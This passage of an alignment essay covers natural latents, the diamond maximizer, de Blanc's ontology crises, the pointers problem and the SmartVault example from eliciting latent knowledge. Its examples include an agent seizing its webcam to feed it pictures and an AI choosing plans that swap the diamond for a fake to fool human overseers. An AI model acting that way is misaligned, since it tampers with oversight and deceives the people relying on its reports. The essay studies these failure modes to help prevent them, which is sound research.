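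Training an AI to pursue an objective can make two networks give different answers even if they gave the same answers on every test beforehand. If a network has a single representation of "living tree", correcting how it classifies one mast disguised as a tree may also correct how it classifies others. If it has separate representations for photographs, maps and forestry reports, the correction may affect only the photographs.

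How often this happens in large models is unknown. Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper in a toy domain, and they don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. Drawing one skull puts little pressure on a network to learn general rules, while a language model has to reuse what it learns across billions of sentences. Still, the experiment shows that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee identical concepts.

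### Natural latents

The theorems above compare networks of the same form, but Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that doesn't depend on how either party is built. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, and their latents may differ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that his latent contains hers.

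Their answer depends on two conditions. A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if the two parts are independent once we know it:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to determine it:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

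The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can determine it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the motion of the molecules in one portion gives us practically no further information about those in a distant one. By contrast, the heights of a parent and child are related through the genes they share, but we can't determine those genes from either height, so they are not a natural latent of the two heights.

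The central theorem is that if a latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and a latent $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Suppose both conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, we can calculate $\Lambda'$ from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so the two calculated values are also independent given $\Lambda$. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

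The theorem tolerates small errors. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ be the information, in bits, that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share when we know $\Lambda$, and let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after we see either part. With $I$ for shared information, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ splits into two terms:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1)$$

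The last term is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$, because $X_1$ nearly determines $\Lambda'$. The other term is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$, because $X_2$ also nearly determines $\Lambda'$ and shares at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ bits with $X_1$. Together they give

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$$

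If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy. Bob's latent is assumed to satisfy mediation, so Alice's is a function of his. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and in that sense Alice and Bob share a variable.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ trivially accounts for everything it has in common with $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob might choose, hers has to be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition. Only natural latents therefore have this guarantee, although other latents may happen to be translatable.

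The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains enough information to determine Alice's. Bob's latent could be the whole of $X_1$, which includes the information in Alice's latent along with everything else in $X_1$. Bob could also store the temperature in encrypted form. By the definition of entropy, his latent would still determine hers, even if nobody could carry out the translation. A theory of shared concepts for alignment would need to limit how hard it is to compute the function from Bob's latent to Alice's, and this theorem doesn't set such a limit.

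### A coin in two batches

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias $\theta$, its probability of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. Someone flips it 1,000 times to get a first batch of results, $X_1$, and then another 1,000 times to get a second, $X_2$.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly. If we don't know the bias, 600 heads in the first batch would lead us to expect about 600 in the second. Once we know that the bias is 0.6, we can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first.

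Redundancy holds only approximately. The share of heads in a batch estimates the bias with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{1000}}$$

which is about 0.016 when the coin is nearly fair. If the bias is 0.6, the two batches might contain 612 and 591 heads. Two observers who each saw one batch would arrive at nearly the same value, even if one thought in probabilities and the other in betting odds.

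Neither observer could recover the bias exactly, though. For their own calculation, Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser variable, whether a batch contains mostly heads or mostly tails. If we see only the second batch, our uncertainty about the majority in the first averages 0.058 bits. The bias mediates without error, so by the theorem it determines the majority to within $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12 bits.

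That average is small, but the error is large in a few cases. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the two batches will practically always have the same majority. For a fair coin, they will have different majorities about half the time, and seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other. Over all possible coins, about 1.8% of pairs of batches disagree, and nearly all of these come from coins with a bias close to 0.5, which are the edge cases of "mostly heads". With 100,000 flips in each batch, the figure would fall to about 0.18%, but the disagreements would still come from the coins nearest 0.5.

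The majority also fails the mediation condition. If all we know is that the coin lands mostly heads, 950 heads in the first batch should still make us expect about 950 in the second. Rounding the bias to a few decimal places is a compromise, because coarse rounding leaves the batches dependent on each other, while fine rounding creates many boundaries at which the two batches can give different rounded values. More flips help with both problems, so the theory works best for variables that leave a lot of evidence in each part of the world.

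### Person, consent and harm

To apply the theorem to a concept like "person", we first have to say what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are. For example, $X_1$ could be a recording of someone's voice and $X_2$ a film of them walking. Either one is normally enough to tell that it came from a human being, and so is a drop of blood or a page of conversation. A living human is therefore a good candidate for an approximate natural latent.

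The difficult cases are those where only some of the usual evidence for a person is present. A patient on a ventilator whose heart still beats after the brain has permanently stopped working has human blood but can't hold a conversation, and an embryo has human cells but can't speak. In these cases, no single variable can be recovered from every part of the evidence, and people who agree on every medical fact still disagree about who counts as a person. The theorem can't settle the dispute, because more than one concept of a person fits the ordinary cases equally well.

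Consent is a harder case. Suppose $X_1$ is the form a patient signs before an operation and $X_2$ is the record the surgeon writes afterwards. Both show that the patient signed, but not whether a relative threatened her the night before. So the natural latent of these two parts is "signed the form", which is also the concept an AI might learn from hospital records.

Larger parts would help, just as larger batches of flips do. If $X_1$ contains every conversation the patient had before the operation and $X_2$ contains everything she says about it in the following year, both will often reveal whether she agreed freely. Society probably also makes a concept like consent more natural, because courts, hospitals and friends all act differently depending on whether someone consented, which leaves traces in many places. But those traces depend on what other people recognized as consent, so if someone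 successfully hides a threat, most of the traces will wrongly indicate that the patient consented.

Harm raises a further difficulty because it depends on a comparison. Suppose a doctor withholds an optional treatment that would have helped, and the patient's illness stays the same. Alice compares the outcome with the patient's earlier condition and sees no harm, while Bob compares it with what the treatment would have achieved and sees harm. They may agree on every prediction about the patient, the doctor and the illness, and no further observation would show which comparison is right. "Injury" is a better candidate for a shared concept, since an X-ray, a limp and a complaint of pain can each reveal a broken leg.

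These are judgments about examples, and a different choice of parts could change them. They suggest that the conditions hold better for the physical component of such concepts than for the component about what people are entitled to, and an objective usually needs both.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem applies if a concept is a natural latent. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the further claim that most human concepts are natural latents and that many different minds will learn them.

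Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it when predicting one part from the other. It is also the largest variable that each part reveals, so a system with missing or unreliable inputs should tend to track it. They add that children learn words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if the children didn't already have most of the candidate concepts, and they cite the measured convergence between networks.

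These are good reasons to expect shared concepts of dogs, trees and temperature. They are weaker reasons to expect shared concepts of values, since children who learn "dog" from three examples still spend years learning what counts as fair.

The hypothesis also depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose a short rope joins two boats drifting on a large lake. Each boat's position shows roughly where the pair is, so the pair's location is an approximate natural latent. We could instead describe the boats by their midpoint and the distance between them. These two quantities may be independent, in which case they have no shared information for a latent to explain, even though the boats are the same.

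A defender can reply that physics supplies a preferred division. Things act locally, and eyes and cameras record what happens at particular places, so almost any observer will start with parts that are separate in space or time. This is a reasonable answer for boats, although physicists find midpoints and distances useful too. It is less convincing for consent, because promises, threats and expectations don't divide neatly into regions of space. Two observers could agree about all the physical regions and still group the evidence about a promise differently.

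A related objection concerns coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities. Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, but physicists have to make choices to describe a system at that level. To calculate the entropy of a gas in classical physics, for instance, they count the arrangements of molecules that look the same at large scale. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so they first have to divide the possibilities into cells, and the entropy they calculate depends on the size of the cells. An observer with other instruments or interests might choose different cells and get different large-scale variables.

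This objection is stronger against entropy than against temperature. We can move the boundaries between portions of a gas, or make the portions twice as large, and still read the same temperature from each. The observer's choice begins to matter when each portion holds only a few molecules. The objection does establish that natural latents are specific to a scale. Beings that lived among individual molecules for a billionth of a second would have no use for temperature, and the theorem doesn't imply that they would learn it.

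Current AI systems learn at the human scale because people made their data. Cameras record light that human eyes can see, photographers point them at things people care about, and writers describe the world in human categories. Two networks could both learn "chair" from such data even if it is a natural category only for creatures that sit. Satellite images and medical scans would widen the range, but people also designed and aimed the instruments that produce them. The convergence observed so far may therefore reflect a shared human point of view more than the structure of the world.

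For alignment, that might be good enough. To specify an objective, people need the AI to share human concepts, whether or not those are the only concepts a mind could have. But an explanation based on data gives weaker assurance than one based on the structure of the world, because developers can change the data. A system that learned mainly from protein simulations, or from experiments it designed itself, might develop useful variables that people don't have. Its training might also do nothing to preserve the concepts it first learned from people.

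The hypothesis is hard to test in its general form because it concerns "most" human concepts and a "wide variety" of minds, so a defender can treat any particular failure as an exception. Individual concepts are easier to test. For consent, for example, researchers could give one panel of judges everything recorded before an operation and a separate panel everything recorded afterwards. The rate at which the panels disagreed would roughly estimate the redundancy error, and the cases they disagreed about would show where it occurs.

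## Finding the intended concept in an unfamiliar world-model

Even if an AI's world-model contains a variable that matches a human concept, developers still have to find that variable and make it the term of the AI's objective. The theorem about natural latents can guarantee only that the information is there. Finding and using it is the main constraint on specifying objectives in shared concepts, and alignment researchers have often studied this problem through a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make diamonds.

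### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up to explain open problems in alignment, asks how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a convenient goal because its amount has a short definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article also removes most of the other difficulties by assuming that the AI has unlimited computing power and no rival AIs.

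The obvious starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its sensory input, gives the most weight to those that have predicted the input best, and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$. To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, we would have to replace the predicted reward with a predicted number of diamonds.

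Suppose the agent sees through a webcam. Each program's output is a prediction of the webcam's signal, so we know what the output means, but we don't know what the program's internal steps mean. One program might contain a model of every atom in the room, in a format nobody has seen. Another might simulate a distant universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and works out what the webcam will show. To count diamonds with the second program, we would have to decode the civilization's thoughts. There is no general rule for getting a diamond count from an arbitrary program.

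Nor could we ask for pictures of diamonds instead. The agent would do best by taking control of its webcam and feeding it pictures.

AIXI-tl is an extreme case, because its programs may have nothing in common except their predictions. Trained neural networks seem less arbitrary. Vec2vec's success in translating between text models would be hard to explain if each model represented text in an unrelated way. Representational convergence therefore makes a network's opacity less of an obstacle than AIXI-tl's, but we would still have to find which internal representation corresponds to the intended concept.

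### A universe without classical atoms

Programmers could avoid the black box by choosing the world-model's format in advance. Suppose they know the chemistry of 1900 and allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

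Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of the permitted hypotheses describes the real universe. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have nuclei. The simplest explanation available to it is that a giant computer in a classical universe is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent would try to maximize diamond in that classical universe, and it isn't clear what this would lead it to do in ours.

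It doesn't help to permit quantum hypotheses if the utility function can't find any carbon in them. Suppose the agent gives a probability of $p$ to the universe being classical. Its utility function finds no type-6 atoms in a quantum universe, so it assigns the same value $c$ to every outcome there. If $D$ is the amount of diamond, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a)=p\;\mathbb{E}[D\mid a,\text{classical}]+(1-p)\,c$$

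The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects what the agent does, even if $p$ is one in a billion. According to Arbital, an agent that cares only about fundamental carbon atoms behaves exactly like one that believes only in them.

A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. This step, called utility rebinding, involves finding what the old term referred to in the new model and rewriting the utility function to count that instead. The ontology identification problem includes both utility rebinding and the original task of finding diamonds in the agent's model.

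The problem would probably arise long before an AI discovered new physics. A realistic AI would describe the world at several levels, thinking about an aircraft's flight in terms of wings and its fuel in terms of atoms. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about what they are made of. In a neural network, ordinary further training could be enough to cause such a change.

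A commenter on the article objected that the problem came from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the AI's model by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real values. If the AI instead learned from experience what "diamond" refers to, its beliefs about diamonds would change along with its model of physics. This is a good reply to the story about classical atoms, and current language models can already explain that diamonds contain nuclei. But it works only if the AI has learned to track diamonds rather than something that normally accompanies them, such as people's belief that a diamond is present.

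### A map from the new model to the old one

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a formula for rebinding in very simple world-models, contrary to the Arbital article's claim that nobody had even a candidate. An agent has an ontological crisis when a change in its model of the world means its goal is no longer well defined.

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 denote the old and new models.

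The agent has a utility function $U$ over the old states. To apply it to the new ones, de Blanc looks for a matrix $\varphi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_r U(r)\,\varphi_{rs}$$

A second matrix, $\psi$, translates in the other direction. The procedure chooses both matrices to minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

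where $D$ is the KL divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. (The sensor terms here follow the paper's explanation in words, because the matrices in its printed formula don't have compatible dimensions.) The first sum is small if each model can stand in for the other. We translate a new state into the old model, perform the action there, translate the result back, and check it against what the new model predicts.

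In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, $\varphi$ translated the new locations, numbered from the left, as follows:

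| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

The translation can't be perfect, because the new model has five locations and the old model has only four. For example, suppose the agent moves left from the right end. In the old model, this takes it to the third location, which $\psi$ translates back to the new model's fourth location with probability 0.715 and to its middle location with probability 0.283. The new model predicts the fourth location with certainty, so this move adds $-\ln 0.715$, or about 0.34, to the total mismatch.

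The middle location had no counterpart in the old corridor, so $\varphi$ divides it almost equally between the old second and third locations. That makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end. But if its goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same matrix would give the middle a utility of about 0.5, even though that goal doesn't determine the middle's value. The programmers might have wanted the agent next to the left end, which would make the middle worth nothing, or anywhere in the left half, which would leave its value unclear.

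The result also depends on both models having the same sensors and actions, which serve as labels that distinguish one end of the corridor from the other. Without these labels, a map that reversed the corridor would fit equally well, just as reflecting the square of oaks and pines preserved all its distances. Even with them, the procedure uses only what the agent can predict. If an original painting and a perfect forgery produced the same sensor readings and responded in the same way to every action, a map that swapped them would fit just as well, and an agent that was supposed to protect the original might protect the forgery.

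De Blanc presented his method as an ad hoc first attempt, too slow for large models and not yet suitable for continuous ones. He expected the old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality, which is close to the reasoning behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis thirteen years later. Evidence that representations converge therefore supports that assumption, but it doesn't help with the middle location or the forgery.

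### Values that concern hidden things

De Blanc's programmers could write the goal down in the first model, but with human values, that model is in someone's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value depends mostly on latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. For example, we care about trees and other people, not the light that reaches our eyes.

Wentworth represents a person as someone who chooses an action $a$ to maximize

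$$\mathbb{E}[u(Z)\mid a,o]$$

where $o$ is what the person has observed, $Z$ stands for the hidden variables in their model of the world, and $u$ is their utility function. What they want is for $u(Z)$ to be high, but they can only act on their estimate of it. For example, you may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, even though you will never find out.

Human values are hard to learn from people's judgments or behavior. If an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they may mark down only the worlds in which they notice mass graves, and the AI may learn that they want atrocities hidden rather than prevented. If it asks them to rank its possible actions, they can't foresee most of the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their world-model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval doctor's. Watching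 what people do can't show how much they care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

Some hidden variables don't correspond to anything real. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear what an AI should do for this person. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a system that has to find its user's sister when the user has no sister.

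An AI meant to help a person must therefore use either the person's world-model, which may predict badly, or its own, which may not contain the variables the person cares about. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the task of finding out what, if anything, those variables correspond to.

He thinks the problem can be solved in at least some cases. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and anyone who studies one tree learns something about the others. An alien or an AI could notice this pattern whatever else it believed. Convergence also suggests that an AI may have a counterpart to our concept of a tree, but it gives us no reason to expect one for our concept of a ghost.

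### Two reporters for one vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a version of the problem closer to how developers build AI systems. They imagine an AI that operates the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI searches through many plans for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

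A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan replaces it with a fake. In the second case, the predictor must have taken the fake into account somehow to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

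The simplest method is to train the reporter on scenes that people can easily judge and hope that it generalizes to harder ones. But two quite different reporters could give perfect answers during training. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people only distinguish between the diamond being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator would look up where the diamond is and pick the option that covers that place. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

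If a plan would fool everyone who watched, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is safe. An AI whose objective relied on the simulator would therefore have an incentive to choose plans that fool people. Wentworth found the same ambiguity in volunteers' labels for trees. In both cases, any mistakes in the training data favour the wrong candidate.

More training answers don't necessarily help. If the two reporters would disagree about a share $q$ of the scenes, the chance that $N$ random scenes include at least one disagreement is

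$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q=0.001$ and 1,000 scenes, this is 63%. But a disagreement is useful only if people label the scene correctly, and the reporters disagree on exactly the scenes that people would mislabel.

One way around this is to have the person who staged a theft label the scene, since they know what happened. A reporter that reasoned well with human concepts could still pass this test by checking for every trick a human might devise. It would fail when the AI found a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues worry that training such assistants could take far more computation than training the original AI.

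As a last resort, people could adopt whichever world-model makes the best predictions. But that model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, a problem called an ontology mismatch. People using it could then predict the next video and still be unable to say whether someone had stolen the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think a clean mismatch, such as when an AI describes everything in terms of atoms, is a helpful picture but not very likely. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which an AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general versions of human ones.

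Convergence is relevant evidence because models that group objects largely as people do are unlikely to represent a diamond on a pedestal in a completely alien way. But the measured match is partial, and none of the evidence comes from AIs that predict the world much better than people can. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also acknowledges that it can't say precisely what a correct translation is, or why we should expect one to exist.

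### Locating the concept

Pärnpuu argues that the ontology identification problem is a family of problems that vary in difficulty and need different solutions. For example, he distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. Separating the tasks that developers face is more useful for judging what convergence can contribute. Developers have to locate a concept in an AI's model, keep the objective tied to it when the model changes, and decide cases that the concept never covered.

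Convergence helps most with locating the concept. If people have identified "diamond" in one network, a map between representations can suggest where to look in another. Researchers have transferred steering directions between language models in this way. Convergence may also make the direct translator easier to learn. If the predictor represents the diamond's location much as people do, translating takes only a short calculation, while simulating a person seems to require a model of human eyesight and reasoning. Training that favours simple solutions would then tend to favour the translator.

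That advantage could easily disappear in a network that has learned from human writing. People often write about what others believe, so the network may already have one variable for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether people think it is. Both would be human concepts and would match human judgments of ordinary scenes. Convergence would then put both on the developers' shortlist, although they want the first and most need to avoid the second.

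Developers could tell these two variables apart by staging scenes in which they know the camera is misleading. This would be good evidence about tricks that people can stage, but weaker evidence about the tricks that Christiano and colleagues worry about, because nobody can stage a trick that depends on unknown physics.

Other clues can narrow the search. Arbital suggests looking for the structure that a concept should have, which for diamond means objects each bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedral arrangement. Another suggestion is to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, though this could also pick out the camera or the photographer. Both methods require a world-model that people can read.

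### Keeping the objective bound

Developers who have found a concept once may have to find it again after the AI learns more. If they found it by searching for structure, they could repeat the search after every update. They could also run the old and new versions of the AI on the same inputs and compare the representations. Convergence would help, because a concept is easy to track between versions when its relations to other concepts have hardly changed.

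This works for concepts that still apply after the change. Carbon is one, because the atoms that chemists had called carbon before the discovery of the nucleus turned out to be those with six protons. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields, while people think of a chair as a single object that lasts. The AI should still say that this is the same chair as a minute ago. The chair's persistence explains why it looks the same, and something in the AI's model has to explain that too. If someone had secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, the explanation would be different, and the AI should say that it is not the same chair.

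Miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease, is a harder case. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and the hosts, who believe in miasma, ask an AI whether miasma was present. The AI knows that a virus made the guests ill. Christiano and colleagues think it should say yes, because the virus produces the pattern that people had explained by miasma. They think it should say no if someone had deliberately poisoned the guests instead. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, because the idea of miasma was never accurate enough to give clear answers.

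Now imagine that the hosts' objective was to rid their city of miasma. The more strongly capable AIs converge on the germ theory of disease, the less likely any of them is to have a variable for miasma, except in its model of what people believe. Convergence may therefore remove some human concepts from every AI at once. In this example people would probably welcome the change, because they ultimately wanted to avoid disease, but an AI could only know that if it understood why they cared about miasma.

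An AI that isn't sure how to reinterpret its objective could sensibly ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them, since "programmer" is also a concept in its world-model. Arbital gives the example of an AI whose objective describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, but whose world-model contains only quantum fields.

### Cases the old concept never settled

Carbon-14 has the same six protons as ordinary carbon but two extra neutrons. It forms the same bonds, so it can form diamond. The classical diamond maximizer's programmers had never heard of neutrons, so their definition didn't specify whether carbon-14 counts. The answer depends on why someone wants diamonds. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. This would matter to someone who wanted a monument to last forever, but not much to someone who wanted a hard drill bit.

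Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. For most of history, people applied the concept to whole human beings, who had all the abilities that seemed relevant. Psychology and neuroscience then divided the mind into parts, and chimpanzees have only some of them. They have empathy and can plan, but they lack recursive language and have a smaller frontal cortex. Rewriting "person" as a list of brain regions and abilities therefore involves a moral decision, even though it looks like a technical translation. The list we choose determines whether chimpanzees count, and so how much an AI that serves persons should care about them.

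Convergent representations can't determine where personhood begins. Two AIs might have identical representations of chimpanzees, and agree with every zoologist about what chimpanzees can do, without those representations settling whether chimpanzees are persons. Even if the AIs gave the same verdict, that would not settle the question, because they may have learned it from the same books. Their agreement would then reflect which view is more common in print.

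The AI could still help people decide. If it represents chimpanzees accurately, for example, it can identify which abilities they share with us and may reveal implications we had overlooked. When people disagree about a case, a model that matches human judgments might also reflect that disagreement, as some vision models did after extra training on human answers. This would help developers find undecided cases before an AI acts on them.

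Arbital suggests separating rebinding from handling undecided cases. We could first ask how an AI should connect "carbon" to nuclei if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and then ask how it should recognize carbon-14 as a new question and refer it to people. Similarity between the old and new models is relevant to the first question, but the second requires the AI to know which differences people care about.

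### Whether the task can be automated

A method that located human concepts without people having to understand the AI's world-model would be extremely useful. In 2022, an argument appeared that no fully automatic method can do this safely from a limited set of examples. It starts from a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set $E$ of easy cases that people can always answer correctly. The imagined method receives examples from $E$ together with a predictor, and produces a reporter that satisfies two requirements:

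- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- Generalization: it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside $E$.

Although neither requirement sounds excessive, a method that meets both can be repeated until it answers every case correctly, as long as suitable predictors are available. If the reporter's new "yes" answers are always right, we can add them to the easy cases, train another predictor and run the method again. Each round settles more cases, and combining the reporters keeps the safety guarantee because none of them ever gives a wrong "yes".

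Some of those cases will require people to extend their concepts, and how they should do so depends on what they value. The original examples contained only factual answers about diamonds and vaults. According to the argument, a method of this kind is therefore impossible, because it would have no source of information about values. The argument's proponents acknowledged that it isn't a formal proof. They also hadn't shown that the process would ever reach the end.

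One reply is that the information comes from an assumption. The argument assumes that, however large the set of easy cases becomes, some predictor will contain a simple calculation that gives correct answers for cases outside it. This is plausible for a question about the location of an intact diamond. But if some of the cases depend on human values, the assumption already implies that some predictor contains the answers, so it's hardly surprising that the method finds them.

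The repetition also requires a perfect safety guarantee. Suppose each round had an independent 1% chance of producing a reporter that gives a wrong "yes". The chance of getting through 100 rounds without an error would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A method that was very reliable but not perfect therefore couldn't extend itself without limit in this way, though the argument's proponents suspected that a weaker guarantee would also lead to trouble.

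The most practical reply is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. If a plan would take the diamond apart and rebuild it atom by atom, the reporter could say the question has no clear answer, and the AI could choose another plan. Christiano and colleagues already limited their aim to questions with unambiguous answers. They thought this might be enough for safety, because if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

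Defenders of the argument answer that a reporter needs to understand human values to know when to stop. They imagine a surgical robot that turns someone's dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest ordinary food and will starve. Turning a dog around is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond, so a rule about shapes won't tell the reporter which changes are suspicious. If the owner has never heard of mirror-image molecules, none of the owner's examples will mention them.

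The dog example seems less damaging than it first appears. Whether the dog will starve is a matter of fact that a good predictor would foresee. The reporter only has to learn that "healthy" concerns how an animal will do later as well as how it looks now, and ordinary examples of sick and healthy dogs could teach that. It would be harder to find a fact that settles what the reporter should say about chimpanzees. Answering "undecided" would be accurate, but the AI couldn't then simply choose a plan that avoids the question, because chimpanzees already exist and many of its plans would affect them.

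## Why rare disagreements matter once an objective is optimized

Suppose developers have found the AI's version of a human concept and used it to specify the AI's objective, and the two concepts agree on every case anyone has checked. The optimization premise can still fail, because the concepts may disagree on later cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of such a pair of concepts in the 1950s.

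An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before some future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colors for an emerald first observed in 2031.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language we start from. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date.

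Nobody expects a neural network to learn "grue", and convergence is some evidence that networks extrapolate in similar ways. The worrying pairs are those in which both concepts are natural, such as "living pine" and "pine-shaped object", or "the patient agreed" and "the patient signed the form". Also, we would have to wait until 2030 for the two rules about emeralds to give different answers, whereas an AI that searches for high-scoring outcomes can create a case in which two concepts disagree.

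### How search changes the weight of a disagreement

Suppose one possible outcome in 1,000 is a false positive, and the AI's concept scores every false positive above every genuine instance. If the AI picks an outcome at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking a false positive. If it draws $N$ outcomes at random and picks the one with the highest score, it picks a false positive whenever there is at least one among the $N$. The probability is

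$$1-0.999^N$$

| Outcomes considered | Chance of picking a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The AI's concept is the same in every row and agrees with the human concept 99.9% of the time. The disagreement would barely lower an average similarity score, but with enough search it determines the result.

The same formula gave the chance that random test scenes would reveal a difference between two reporters for the vault. Testing and searching can both find rare cases, but an AI can usually search far more outcomes than people can test. If one outcome in 100,000 is a false positive, people who check 1,000 random outcomes have a 1% chance of seeing one, while an AI that searches a million has a 99.995% chance of choosing one.

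This result depends on false positives getting the highest scores. If their scores have the same distribution as those of genuine instances, each of the $N$ outcomes is equally likely to score highest, and the chance of picking a false positive stays at 0.1% however large $N$ is. If every false positive scores below every genuine instance, the AI picks a false positive only when all $N$ outcomes are, so a larger $N$ makes that less likely.

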